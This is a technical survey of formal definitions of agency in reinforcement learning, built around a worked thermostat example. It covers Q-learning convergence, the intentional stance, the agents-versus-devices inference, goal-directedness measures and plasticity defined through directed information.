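# Formal definitions of agency for learning systems, and what bounded agents converge to

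## Agents, environments and the signals between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to make good decisions over time. Its standard model has two parts, an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent could be a warehouse robot, a program learning backgammon, or a bedroom thermostat.

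Textbooks define the environment exactly, most often as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. They give no comparable definition of the agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this habit the "environment spotlight". They point out that researchers can readily name the MDP as a canonical mathematical model of an environment, but have no clear answer when asked for one of an agent. A popular learning algorithm doesn't qualify because it is a single agent, whereas the MDP describes a broad family of problems. They add that the field struggles to say precisely how "model-based" agents differ from "model-free" ones. The other two dogmas they identify are treating learning as a search that stops once it finds a solution, and assuming that reward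 can express every goal.

The diagnosis needs some qualification, since definitions of an agent do exist. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) described an agent as a mapping from everything it has perceived so far to an action. Abel and colleagues grant that several recent proposals agree on many points. But the field has not settled on one definition, and it lacks general results about agents to match those it has about MDPs. In October 2026, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* still listed as a research goal a rigorous model of how an agent's policies, histories, budgets and constraints interact.

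### The basic definitions

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives a concise set of definitions. A thermostat in a draughty room can illustrate all of them.

An *interface* is a pair of sets $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O})$, where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the actions an agent can emit and $\mathcal{O}$ contains the observations it can receive. $\mathcal{A}$ must have at least two actions so that the agent has a choice. For the thermostat, $\mathcal{A} = \{\text{on}, \text{off}\}$ and $\mathcal{O} = \{\text{cold}, \text{warm}\}$.

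A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far:

$$h_t = a_0 o_1 a_1 o_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_t, \qquad \mathcal{H} = \bigcup_{t=0}^{\infty} (\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O})^t.$$

The empty history $h_0$ counts too. "On, cold, on, warm" is one of the thermostat's sixteen possible histories of length two.

An *environment* is a function $e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$, where $\Delta(\mathcal{O})$ is the set of probability distributions over observations. It gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. Suppose the room starts cold. Heating a cold room makes it warm with probability 0.8, and heating a warm room always keeps it warm. With the heater off, a warm room stays warm with probability 0.8, and a cold room always stays cold.

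An *agent* is a function $\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$ from histories to distributions over actions. The thermostat is the function that returns "on" when the last observation was cold, or when there is none yet, and "off" when it was warm. An agent is thus a policy that may depend on the whole past, and Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between the two. A learning program, with all its updates, is also a single unchanging function, because $\lambda$ specifies what the program would do after every possible history, and learning appears only as different behaviour after different histories.

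A *realizable history* is one that a given agent and environment produce with non-zero probability:

$$\Pr(h_t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \lambda(a_k \mid h_k)\, e(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k), \qquad \mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e} = \{ h \in \mathcal{H} : \Pr(h) > 0 \}.$$

For each step in the history, the product includes the probability of the action and then of the observation that followed it. "On, warm, off, warm" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it qualifies. No history that opens with "off" qualifies, because this thermostat always begins with "on".

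The companion paper, *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), gives the formula above with incorrect indices, though its intended meaning is clear. Its history $h_t$ ends at $o_{t-1}$, one pair short of the $t$ pairs it should contain, and its product uses $e(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$. A history $h_k$ of the right length already ends in $o_k$, so that factor would give the probability of an observation the agent has already received.

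A *reward function* $r : \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O} \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a number to each step. Let the thermostat earn 1 for every warm observation and lose 0.5 every time it emits "on". Using a single number is a substantive assumption. Abel and colleagues explain that a reward function of the usual kind can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms: von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for expected utility and one about timing. The first, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be comparable. Someone who holds that happiness and justice are incomparable has preferences that no such function can represent.

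*Performance* turns the stream of rewards into a score. It is a bounded function $v(\lambda, e \mid h)$ of an agent, an environment and a history, and it summarises the rewards the agent will receive after that history. Writing $R_t$ for the reward $r(a_t, o_{t+1})$ on the step after $h_t$, the two usual choices are the average reward

$$v(\lambda, e \mid h_t) = \liminf_{k \to \infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \mathbb{E}_{\lambda,e}[R_t + \dots + R_{t+k} \mid H_t = h_t]$$

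and the discounted reward, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$:

$$v(\lambda, e \mid h_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}_{\lambda,e}[R_{t+i} \mid H_t = h_t], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

In the long run the thermostat's room is warm 80% of the time and the heater runs on the other 20% of steps, so the average reward is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. A thermostat jammed on "on" eventually has a permanently warm room and an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the discounted score with $\gamma = 0.9$, let $W$ and $C$ be the working thermostat's performance after a warm and a cold observation. They satisfy

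$$W = 0.8 + 0.9\,(0.8W + 0.2C), \qquad C = 0.3 + 0.9\,(0.8W + 0.2C),$$

which gives $W = 7.1$ and $C = 6.6$. The reinforcement learning problem is then to find, among the agents a designer has available, one with the highest performance in the given environment.

### Bandits, MDPs and hidden states

The function $e$ may depend on the whole past, and the setup so far does not include a state of the environment. Familiar models restrict this dependence. In a *bandit*, the next observation depends only on the latest action, as with a row of slot machines whose odds never change. In an MDP, it depends on the latest action and the current state, which the agent observes directly. The thermostat's room is an MDP whose state is the last observation, because earlier history does not improve predictions once that observation is known.

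A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, still has a state, but the agent can't observe it directly. For example, if the room has a window that somebody else opens and closes out of the sensor's view, a single cold reading is ambiguous. Several cold readings in a row with the heater running are evidence that the window is open, so the earlier history matters again.

The general function $e$ covers all of these cases, and Abel and colleagues note in their convergence paper that it can express the same kinds of problem as a POMDP with infinitely many states. Every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and dynamic programming will find one by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Both results depend on states, which the more general $e$ does not provide. Histories are a poor substitute because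 a history grows with every step and so never occurs twice in the same run. Without some other way of grouping histories, there is no repeated situation in which to compare what an agent does now with what it did before.

### What convergence has usually meant

That loss matters most for convergence. A sequence of random numbers $X_1, X_2, \dots$ converges to $z$ with probability one if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, the sequence almost surely stays within $\epsilon$ of $z$ from some point on. To say that an agent converges, one first has to pick a sequence. In a bandit, the obvious choice is the agent's distribution over arms as time passes, and in an MDP it is the agent's policy over states.

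Q-learning is the classic case. It keeps a table with one entry for each state $x$ and action $a$, an estimate of the discounted reward for taking $a$ in $x$ and behaving optimally afterwards. After the $n$th step, with reward $r_n$ and next state $y_n$, it changes the entry for the pair it has just tried:

$$Q_n(x,a) = (1-\alpha_n)\,Q_{n-1}(x,a) + \alpha_n\big[r_n + \gamma \max_b Q_{n-1}(y_n, b)\big].$$

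All the other entries stay the same. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that every entry converges to its optimal value with probability one. Their theorem requires bounded rewards, a look-up table, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. For each state-action pair, the step sizes $\alpha$ used on successive visits must also have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of $1/(i+1)$ on the $i$th visit meets both requirements. The infinite sum lets an estimate move far enough to correct a bad initial guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise from random rewards and transitions die away.

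For the thermostat's room with $\gamma = 0.9$, the table has four entries. In a warm room, they converge to 7.1 for "off" and 6.89 for "on"; in a cold room, they converge to 6.6 for "on" and 5.94 for "off". Once every entry is within 0.1 of its limit, picking the action with the larger entry in each state reproduces the working thermostat exactly. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the general version, in which the policy that picks the highest entry in each state becomes optimal in the limit as the table converges.

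The proof shows how the result depends on the environment's state. Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order, with the initial guesses at the bottom. The deck defines an artificial decision process. To take action $a$ in state $x$, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same $x$ and $a$, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to that card's step size. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the cards below. If it lands tails, the player keeps searching, and on reaching the bottom takes the initial guess and stops. One lemma shows that the table after $n$ steps holds exactly the optimal values of this process with $n$ cards. A second shows that the process's rewards and transition probabilities approach those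 of the real environment as the deck grows.

The argument requires every state-action pair to recur infinitely often. If whole histories were used as states, this requirement would fail because no state would ever occur twice.

There is little reason to doubt the theorem where its assumptions hold. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved that Q-learning converges on finite MDPs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Zhang did this because published convergence proofs in the field often contain errors. Zhang's examples include a major result in a peer-reviewed 2012 paper that was entirely wrong, judging by the paper's erratum, and a major gap in the first edition of a standard textbook that the second edition repairs.

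A designer who doesn't know the environment's state can still run Q-learning on whatever the agent perceives. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, proved that the table can still converge if long-run averages converge and every pair of perceived state and action keeps occurring. The limit solves an equation of the usual form, but with long-run frequencies in place of true transition probabilities. In the room with the hidden window, the entry for "cold, on" would blend open-window and closed-window steps in whatever proportion the run produced them. Convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the entries are accurate, and Kara and Yüksel treat the meaning of the limit as a separate question that takes further assumptions to answer.

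### What the function leaves out

Defining an agent as a function from histories to actions removes the need for an environment state, but the definition is extremely permissive because even a constant function satisfies it. The jammed thermostat is an agent, and so is a rock on a hillside, given the actions "roll" and "stay" and a function that always returns "roll". Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, accept this sort of result. They describe a clock as a degenerate agent with an empty stream of percepts, and call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

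The formal distinction between agent and environment is a matter of labels. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) let either side send the first signal, and observe that swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. By the formal definition alone, a room is as much an agent as its thermostat. The same researchers suggest that a machine whose inputs cannot affect its outputs probably lacks agency, but this does not follow from the formal definition.

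The function also contains no goal. For Russell and Subramanian, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. If the price of heating in the thermostat's utility function is cut from 0.5 to 0.1, the jammed device scores 0.9 and the working one 0.78, although neither device has changed. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a stricter account, on which an agent needs a boundary, must be the source of its own actions, and must have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. They also point out that goals are easy to attribute, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having 20° as its goal.

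The last omission is the machinery that computes the actions. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function from the agent program that implements it, since very different programs can implement the same function. Russell and Norvig compare a printed table of square roots with a few lines of code that compute the same answers; for chess, they estimate that the table would need about $35^{100}$ entries. Russell and Subramanian write $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$ for the set of agent functions that some program can implement on a machine $M$ while producing each action on time. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, since a computable function only has to return its answer eventually. For example, a program that searches a chess position to the end of the game would find the best move, but far too late to play it within the time limit.

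Defining an agent without reference to the environment's state leaves two questions open. The first is which systems count as agents, if a rock meets the definition. The second is what an agent with finite resources converges to, when there is no environment state against which to measure convergence.

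## Defining an agent by the goal that best explains its behaviour

A rock meets the formal definition of an agent, but we predict its path using physics rather than goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of minds on this difference. In the *physical stance*, an observer predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its supposed beliefs and desires. Researchers who study *as-if agency* ask when the intentional stance fits, and leave open whether a "true" agent needs anything more.

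*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Newtonian physics directly predicts its parabolic path, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the path's shape. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. "It wants to win at Go" is a shorter description of the network than a mechanical one, which would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights.

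### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues formalise this comparison by having an observer record a history and calculate how probable the system's actions were under each of two hypotheses.

Under the first hypothesis, the system is a *device*, which maps histories directly to distributions over actions. This is all that the earlier definition of an agent required, so "agent" has a narrower meaning here. The observer doesn't know which device it might be, and so averages over a set of them with prior weights $w_d$:

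$$M_d(h_t) = \sum_d w_d \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} d(a_k \mid h_k).$$

Under the second hypothesis, the system is an agent that pursues a goal, which a utility function $u$ represents. For each $u$, the observer works out the set $\mathcal{A}^*_k$ of optimal actions at each step. The model allows for mistakes: the agent picks an optimal action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. Since the observer doesn't know $\epsilon$ either, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. If $T^+$ of the $T$ actions were optimal, the result is

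$$\pi_u(h_T) = \prod_{a_k \in \mathcal{A}^*_k} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}^*_k|} \prod_{a_k \notin \mathcal{A}^*_k} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - |\mathcal{A}^*_k|} \cdot \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}, \qquad M_g(h_T) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(h_T).$$

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_d(h) + M_g(h)}.$$

The method is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. But this method outputs a probability that the system has a goal at all.

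### The gridworld experiments

To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis allowed four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to its context, meaning the kind of cell in front of it and its own last action. There are 24 contexts and four actions, and so about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. With a uniform prior over the action probabilities in each context, the device mixture is

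$$M_d(h) = \prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + 3)!},$$

where $T_c$ counts the visits to context $c$ and $T_{c,i}$ counts how often the triangle took action $i$ there.

The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so the lower score marks the better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
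| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Takes a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Changes goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The triangle took a slow route, using 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions explain the route even less well than a goal does.

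The wall-following result is less clear-cut than it looks, because Orseau and colleagues concede that one might describe this triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but they did not include that among the four goals they tested. They also misprint the log-probability against agency as 17.24. It should be about 25.5, the difference between the scores, though the verdict is the same with either figure.

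Neither hypothesis explains the random walk well. A model that gave each action probability 1/4 would score 138.6, better than both. The 92% probability of a device means only that the device mixture fit less badly than the other hypothesis.

An agent that changes goals looks incompetent to an observer who assumes it has a single fixed goal. Under that assumption, the agent score for the fifth run was 92.14, much worse than the device score. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent hypothesis cover sequences of goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of changing goal at step $t$, and the score improved to 30.30. If no switch occurs, this adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ to the score, or 4.6 after 100 steps. Their account of the run gives the first target as magenta in one place and blue in another, but in both the triangle ends up heading for the green balloon.

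### How the priors move the answer

To see where such probabilities come from, suppose the triangle keeps moving right along an empty corridor for ten more steps, with the same context at each step. Suppose also that "right" is the only optimal action for reaching the red balloon and is never optimal for reaching the other three.

For the red goal all ten actions are optimal, so $\pi_u = 1/11$. With a weight of 1/4, that contributes 1/44 to the agent mixture, and the other goals add only about a millionth. The device mixture gives $3!\,10!/13! = 6/1716$, or 1/286. The probability of an agent is therefore

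$$\frac{1/44}{1/44 + 1/286} \approx 0.87.$$

This probability depends heavily on choices the observer made beforehand. If the observer starts with a 10% probability of agency instead of 50%, it falls to 0.42. If the observer keeps the 50% starting point but allows 26 equally weighted goals, and the run is optimal for only one of them, the two hypotheses are equally probable. With 100 such goals, the probability of an agent is 0.21.

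The result also depends on the allowance for mistakes. If neither agents nor devices ever make mistakes, a quarter of the goals and a quarter of the devices predict this run perfectly, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.5 however long the run continues. The whole advantage of the agent hypothesis comes from allowing for mistakes, even though this run contains none. An agent has a single unknown error rate, whereas a device has an unknown probability for each of four actions, so the device mixture spreads its probability more widely.

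A universal prior doesn't remove the problem. Orseau and colleagues consider giving every computable device a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. One such program is an interpreter that takes any goal and computes what to do. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, the odds in favour of agency can never exceed about $2^c$ to 1, whatever the system does. A prior that also penalises long computations weakens this bound, but then the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the computation its planning takes, so nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest an ad hoc remedy, which is to square the weight of each goal, from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$.

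### Every behaviour fits some goal

The four balloons limited the goals that the agent hypothesis could use. Without such a limit, some goal fits any behaviour. For example, if the reward is zero for every action and observation, every agent has a performance of zero in every environment, so every agent is optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore can't recover a goal from behaviour alone.

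Even if we exclude the zero reward, many rewards still explain the same behaviour. The thermostat from the previous section earned 1 for each warm observation and lost 0.5 for each step of heating. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same thermostat is optimal for any heating penalty between about 0.24 and 2.86, so we can't use its behaviour to single out one penalty in that range.

Simon McGregor, a co-author of *Agents and Devices*, later worked out with timorl and Virgo how far this freedom extends. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) sets out their ideas informally, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) supplies the proofs. Their basic object is a *transducer*, which consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that takes that output and an input and returns another transducer. A system's *policy* is a transducer that receives sensor values and emits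 actions. It carries the same information as a function from histories to actions, but the transducer form makes it easy to describe what remains after each exchange, which is again a policy.

A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes the system's actions as input and outputs sensor values. It also outputs a signal, never seen by the system, that is either $\top$ (success) or $\bot$ (no success). A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, an observer may consistently attribute to the system the goal of success and the belief that the world works as that teleo-environment does, even if the real world works quite differently.

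Every system can be interpreted as optimal in at least one environment. In what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, success never occurs, so every policy has a success probability of zero and all are optimal. The same is true when the reward is always zero.

A stricter requirement is that there be a teleo-environment for which the observed policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a teleo-environment exists exactly when the policy is deterministic. A policy that randomises can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of two different policies, and its success probability is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the mixture.

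In the other direction, a test can be constructed for any deterministic policy, including that of a rock, a jammed thermostat or a chess program. The environment emits random sensor values and grants success with probability 3/4 at each step until an action differs from the policy's, after which success never occurs. The original policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success, and therefore of never succeeding.

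### Beliefs that update

An attribution of beliefs is more convincing if it remains consistent over time. Suppose a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment $e$, and the system then emits action $a$ and receives sensor value $s$. McGregor and colleagues prove that the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of $e$. They call this update *value-laden filtering*. It is Bayesian, but it conditions on $\bot$ as well as $a$ and $s$, which means it assumes that success did not occur on that step, even though success may have occurred and the system has no information about it.

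An example shows the reason for this odd assumption. On the first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters world X; otherwise it enters world Y. It can't distinguish the two worlds from its sensor readings. Action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y. Ordinary Bayesian updating leaves the system 90% confident that it is in X, which favours A. But in X the system has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. Always choosing B raises the total probability of success from 0.9 to 1, so a system following the best policy acts as if it were certain to be in Y.

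The peculiarity comes from the attribution, not the system. An observer can replace $e$ with a version in which success happens at most once. Every policy has the same probability of success in both versions, and ordinary updating works in the new one. The same behaviour therefore supports two different accounts of how the system's beliefs change.

The proof is by contradiction. If a better continuation existed after some exchange, splicing it into the optimal policy at that point would give a better policy overall. The argument requires the spliced policy to be available, which it may not be for a system with limited memory.

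McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a puzzle from decision theory. A driver has to turn off a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and the driver can't remember passing any. The driver can only choose a fixed probability $p$ of turning off at each exit, so the chance of success is $(1-p)p$. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

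Suppose the driver passes the first exit. In the updated problem the right move is to exit at once, and a memoryless policy with $p$ close to 1 would almost certainly succeed. The driver's policy succeeds only half the time, so it is no longer optimal under the updated beliefs. "Continue, then exit" would fix this, but it requires memory. The link with determinism also fails here, because the uniquely optimal memoryless policy in the original problem, $p = 1/2$, is random.

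### Whether the definition is empty

If every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, the term "agent" seems to exclude nothing. McGregor and colleagues call their result on deterministic policies "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by a special feature of optimal behaviour. They name *Agents and Devices* as an approach that would have to meet this challenge.

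Their own reply is that an observer chooses whether to adopt the intentional stance, and can often choose among several versions of it. In Dennett's account, some systems stand out because the intentional stance is more productive for them than the physical stance. The artificial test environment does badly by that standard. Writing it down requires already having the whole policy, so it predicts nothing new. The description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the network's weights, and it supports predictions about positions nobody has tried.

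This reply saves the definition, but it makes agency a matter of degree that depends on the observer's knowledge and on which goals the observer is willing to consider. Orseau and colleagues accept this when they call their probability subjective. Their method can withstand the no-go theorem only because the prior gives little or no weight to contrived goals. If the agent mixture included a test environment for every device, the probability of agency could never fall below some fixed level, however mechanical the behaviour.

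McGregor and colleagues also admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better than others. They suspect that one can be found in bounded rationality, the study of decision-making with limited resources.

Another way to narrow the options is to look inside the system. McGregor and colleagues describe earlier work by Biehl and Virgo (2022), who interpret a system as solving a POMDP. An interpretation assigns each internal state of the system a belief about the hidden state of the environment, and the beliefs must change consistently as new observations arrive. A thermostat that counted consecutive cold readings might qualify, if each count matched the right probability that a window was open. But when such interpretations exist, they are not unique either.

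### Measuring goal-directedness in trained systems

Several researchers have since tried to measure how strongly a trained system pursues goals, partly because a capable AI system with an unintended goal could be dangerous. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start from a known utility function. For each attainable level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent pursuit of the goal at every level of competence. The system's goal-directedness score depends on how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts its actual policy.

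In a single choice where "on" is worth 1 and "off" is worth 0, the most random policy with an expected utility of 0.9 picks "on" 90% of the time. On this model, a system that always picks "on" is perfectly predictable, and a coin-flipper is as unpredictable as possible. A system that always picks "off" is also perfectly predictable, because an expected utility of 0 is attainable too. The measure therefore shows whether a utility function helps to predict behaviour, not whether the system achieves high utility.

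Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't require the observer to name a goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy: picking one at random, or picking a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it. Goal-directedness is the ratio

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

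where $p$ is the probability that the policy came from a reward function, if both sources were equally likely at the start. In the corridor example, the agent probability of 0.87 corresponds to a ratio of 6.5. The practical advantage is that a classifier can learn to estimate $p$ from examples.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small MDPs, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. Policies built for a reward were less likely to choose actions that left the state unchanged, and this was the most useful clue for telling the two kinds apart. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems, scoring either one random token in each sequence or all of them, as stand-ins for sparse and dense rewards. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could also tell these two kinds of model apart when they had learned from a different set of maths problems.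 This is evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but much weaker evidence about goals, because the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on single tokens pursues a goal more than the other does.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes of a model's internal representations with behavioural tests, including controlled changes to the environment and tasks with several goals. Changing the environment is a sensible response to underdetermination. In the thermostat example, heating penalties of 0.3 and 0.8 lead to the same behaviour in the original room. If a warm room left unheated stays warm only half the time, heating it is better under the lower penalty but not under the higher one. Each such change rules out some goals, though never the zero reward.

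### Agency without reward maximisation

Two proposals from 2026 question whether maximising reward should define agency. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) treats agency as inference. The agent starts with a weighted mixture of all computable programs of a certain kind, each of which generates complete histories, including actions. It updates the weights as observations arrive, then samples a program and acts as that program would.

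The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs predict the same responses from the world but recommend different actions. If the agent updated on its own action, it would grow more confident in the program that recommended it, without having learned anything about the world. The outside observer in Orseau and colleagues' work does use the system's actions as evidence, because those actions are what the observer is trying to explain.

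Ortega compares each action with what the world would have produced in the agent's place. In a classroom version, the world presents a stream of questions, and a hidden coin toss decides whether the world or the agent answers each one. If the probability that the agent must answer is at most $\rho$ and the true program has initial weight $w$, the expected total divergence from the right answers is at most $\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\ln(1/w)$. When each question has a single right answer, the same bound applies to the expected number of mistakes. With a fair coin and $w = 2^{-20}$, the agent makes fewer than 14 mistakes on average over an infinite run.

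The agent can learn any computable rule in this way, including reward maximisation. However, the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot tell in advance which questions it will have to answer, and the mixture is an ideal that no real computer could run. Because the agent's purpose comes from the examples it sees, the theory explains how an agent acquires a goal better than it explains what it means to have one.

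Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, keep reward maximisation but argue that it is not enough when the agent has no Markov state to rely on. They point to actions such as tidying a workspace or writing a note, which earn no immediate reward but make the world easier to act in. They propose a second principle, *coherence*, meaning a good fit between agent and environment. To express it, they replace the real numbers in the usual value calculation with complex ones. An environmental feature $\phi$ and an agent's weight $w$ then each have a size and an angle, and combine as

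$$w^*\phi = |w||\phi|\,[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i \sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)].$$

When the angles match, the product is real and as large as possible. When they differ by 60 degrees, the real part is half that size, and the imaginary part represents unresolved confusion. The proposal is conceptual so far, with no algorithm or experiments.

Harutyunyan and colleagues distinguish whether behaviour ends up maximising reward from whether maximising reward drives it. This is their answer to the objection that reward explains the tidying after all, because a tidy workspace pays off later. As-if agency can't settle whether maximising reward drives the behaviour, because it is based only on external behaviour, and any behaviour that coherence might produce is also optimal for some goal.

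## Defining an agent by influence in both directions

Agency can be defined without goals. An agent's actions affect what it later observes, and its observations affect what it later does. A rock on a hillside lacks the second kind of influence, and so does a thermostat stuck in the "on" position. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues measure both kinds in bits and suggest that a system is an agent exactly when both are greater than zero.

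### Information with a direction

The measurement starts from *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a random variable $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after learning $Y$. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

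The mutual information between a fair coin toss $X$ and $Y$ is 1 bit if $Y$ is a copy of $X$, and 0 if $Y$ is a separate toss.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so a high value doesn't reveal whether actions influence observations or the reverse. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two by following the order of events. Number the steps from 1 to $n$, let each action $A_i$ come just before the observation $O_i$, and write $A_{1:i}$ for the first $i$ actions. The information from actions to observations is

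$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term is the amount that the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. In the other direction there is a delay, because an action can respond only to observations that came before it:

$$I(O_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

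The hooked arrow marks the delay. Abel and colleagues write their main definition of plasticity with the plain arrow and add that the hooked one is available where needed. It is needed here because they also assume that actions come first. With the plain arrow, a system that chooses each action by a fair coin toss, in an environment that echoes every action back, would score 1 bit of plasticity per step even though it ignores everything it observes.

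### Empowerment and plasticity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as the most information that a sequence of actions, chosen in advance, can carry into the observation that follows it. Capdepuy (2011) allowed agents that react along the way and used directed information instead. For a set of agents $\Lambda$ and an environment $e$, this gives

$$\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda, e) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}).$$

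*Plasticity* is the counterpart for an agent $\lambda$ and a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n}).$$

To cover any stretch of a run, Abel and colleagues define the *generalized directed information*. It measures the flow from one window of a sequence to a window of another:

$$I(X_{a:b} \to Y_{c:d}) = \sum_{k=\max(a,c)}^{d} I(Y_k; X_{a:\min(k,b)} \mid Y_{1:k-1}, X_{1:a-1}).$$

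Conditioning on what happened before the window removes some false signs of influence. For example, if an event before the window determined both a later action and a later observation, the formula doesn't count their agreement as influence.

The new measure contains Capdepuy's as a special case. The paper also claims to recover the 2005 version, but its proof doesn't show this. The proof ends with the information about all $n$ observations, whereas the 2005 formula, as the paper states it, counts only the last one. If three actions are chosen by coin toss and each observation echoes the action before it, the proof's expression gives 3 bits and the 2005 formula gives 1 bit.

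Plasticity towards a given environment is positive exactly when, at some step,

$$H(A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}) > H(A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}, O_{1:i-1}),$$

that is, when knowing the observations makes the next action easier to predict. Agents that always use the same distribution over actions have zero plasticity, as do agents whose actions depend only on the time or on their own earlier actions.

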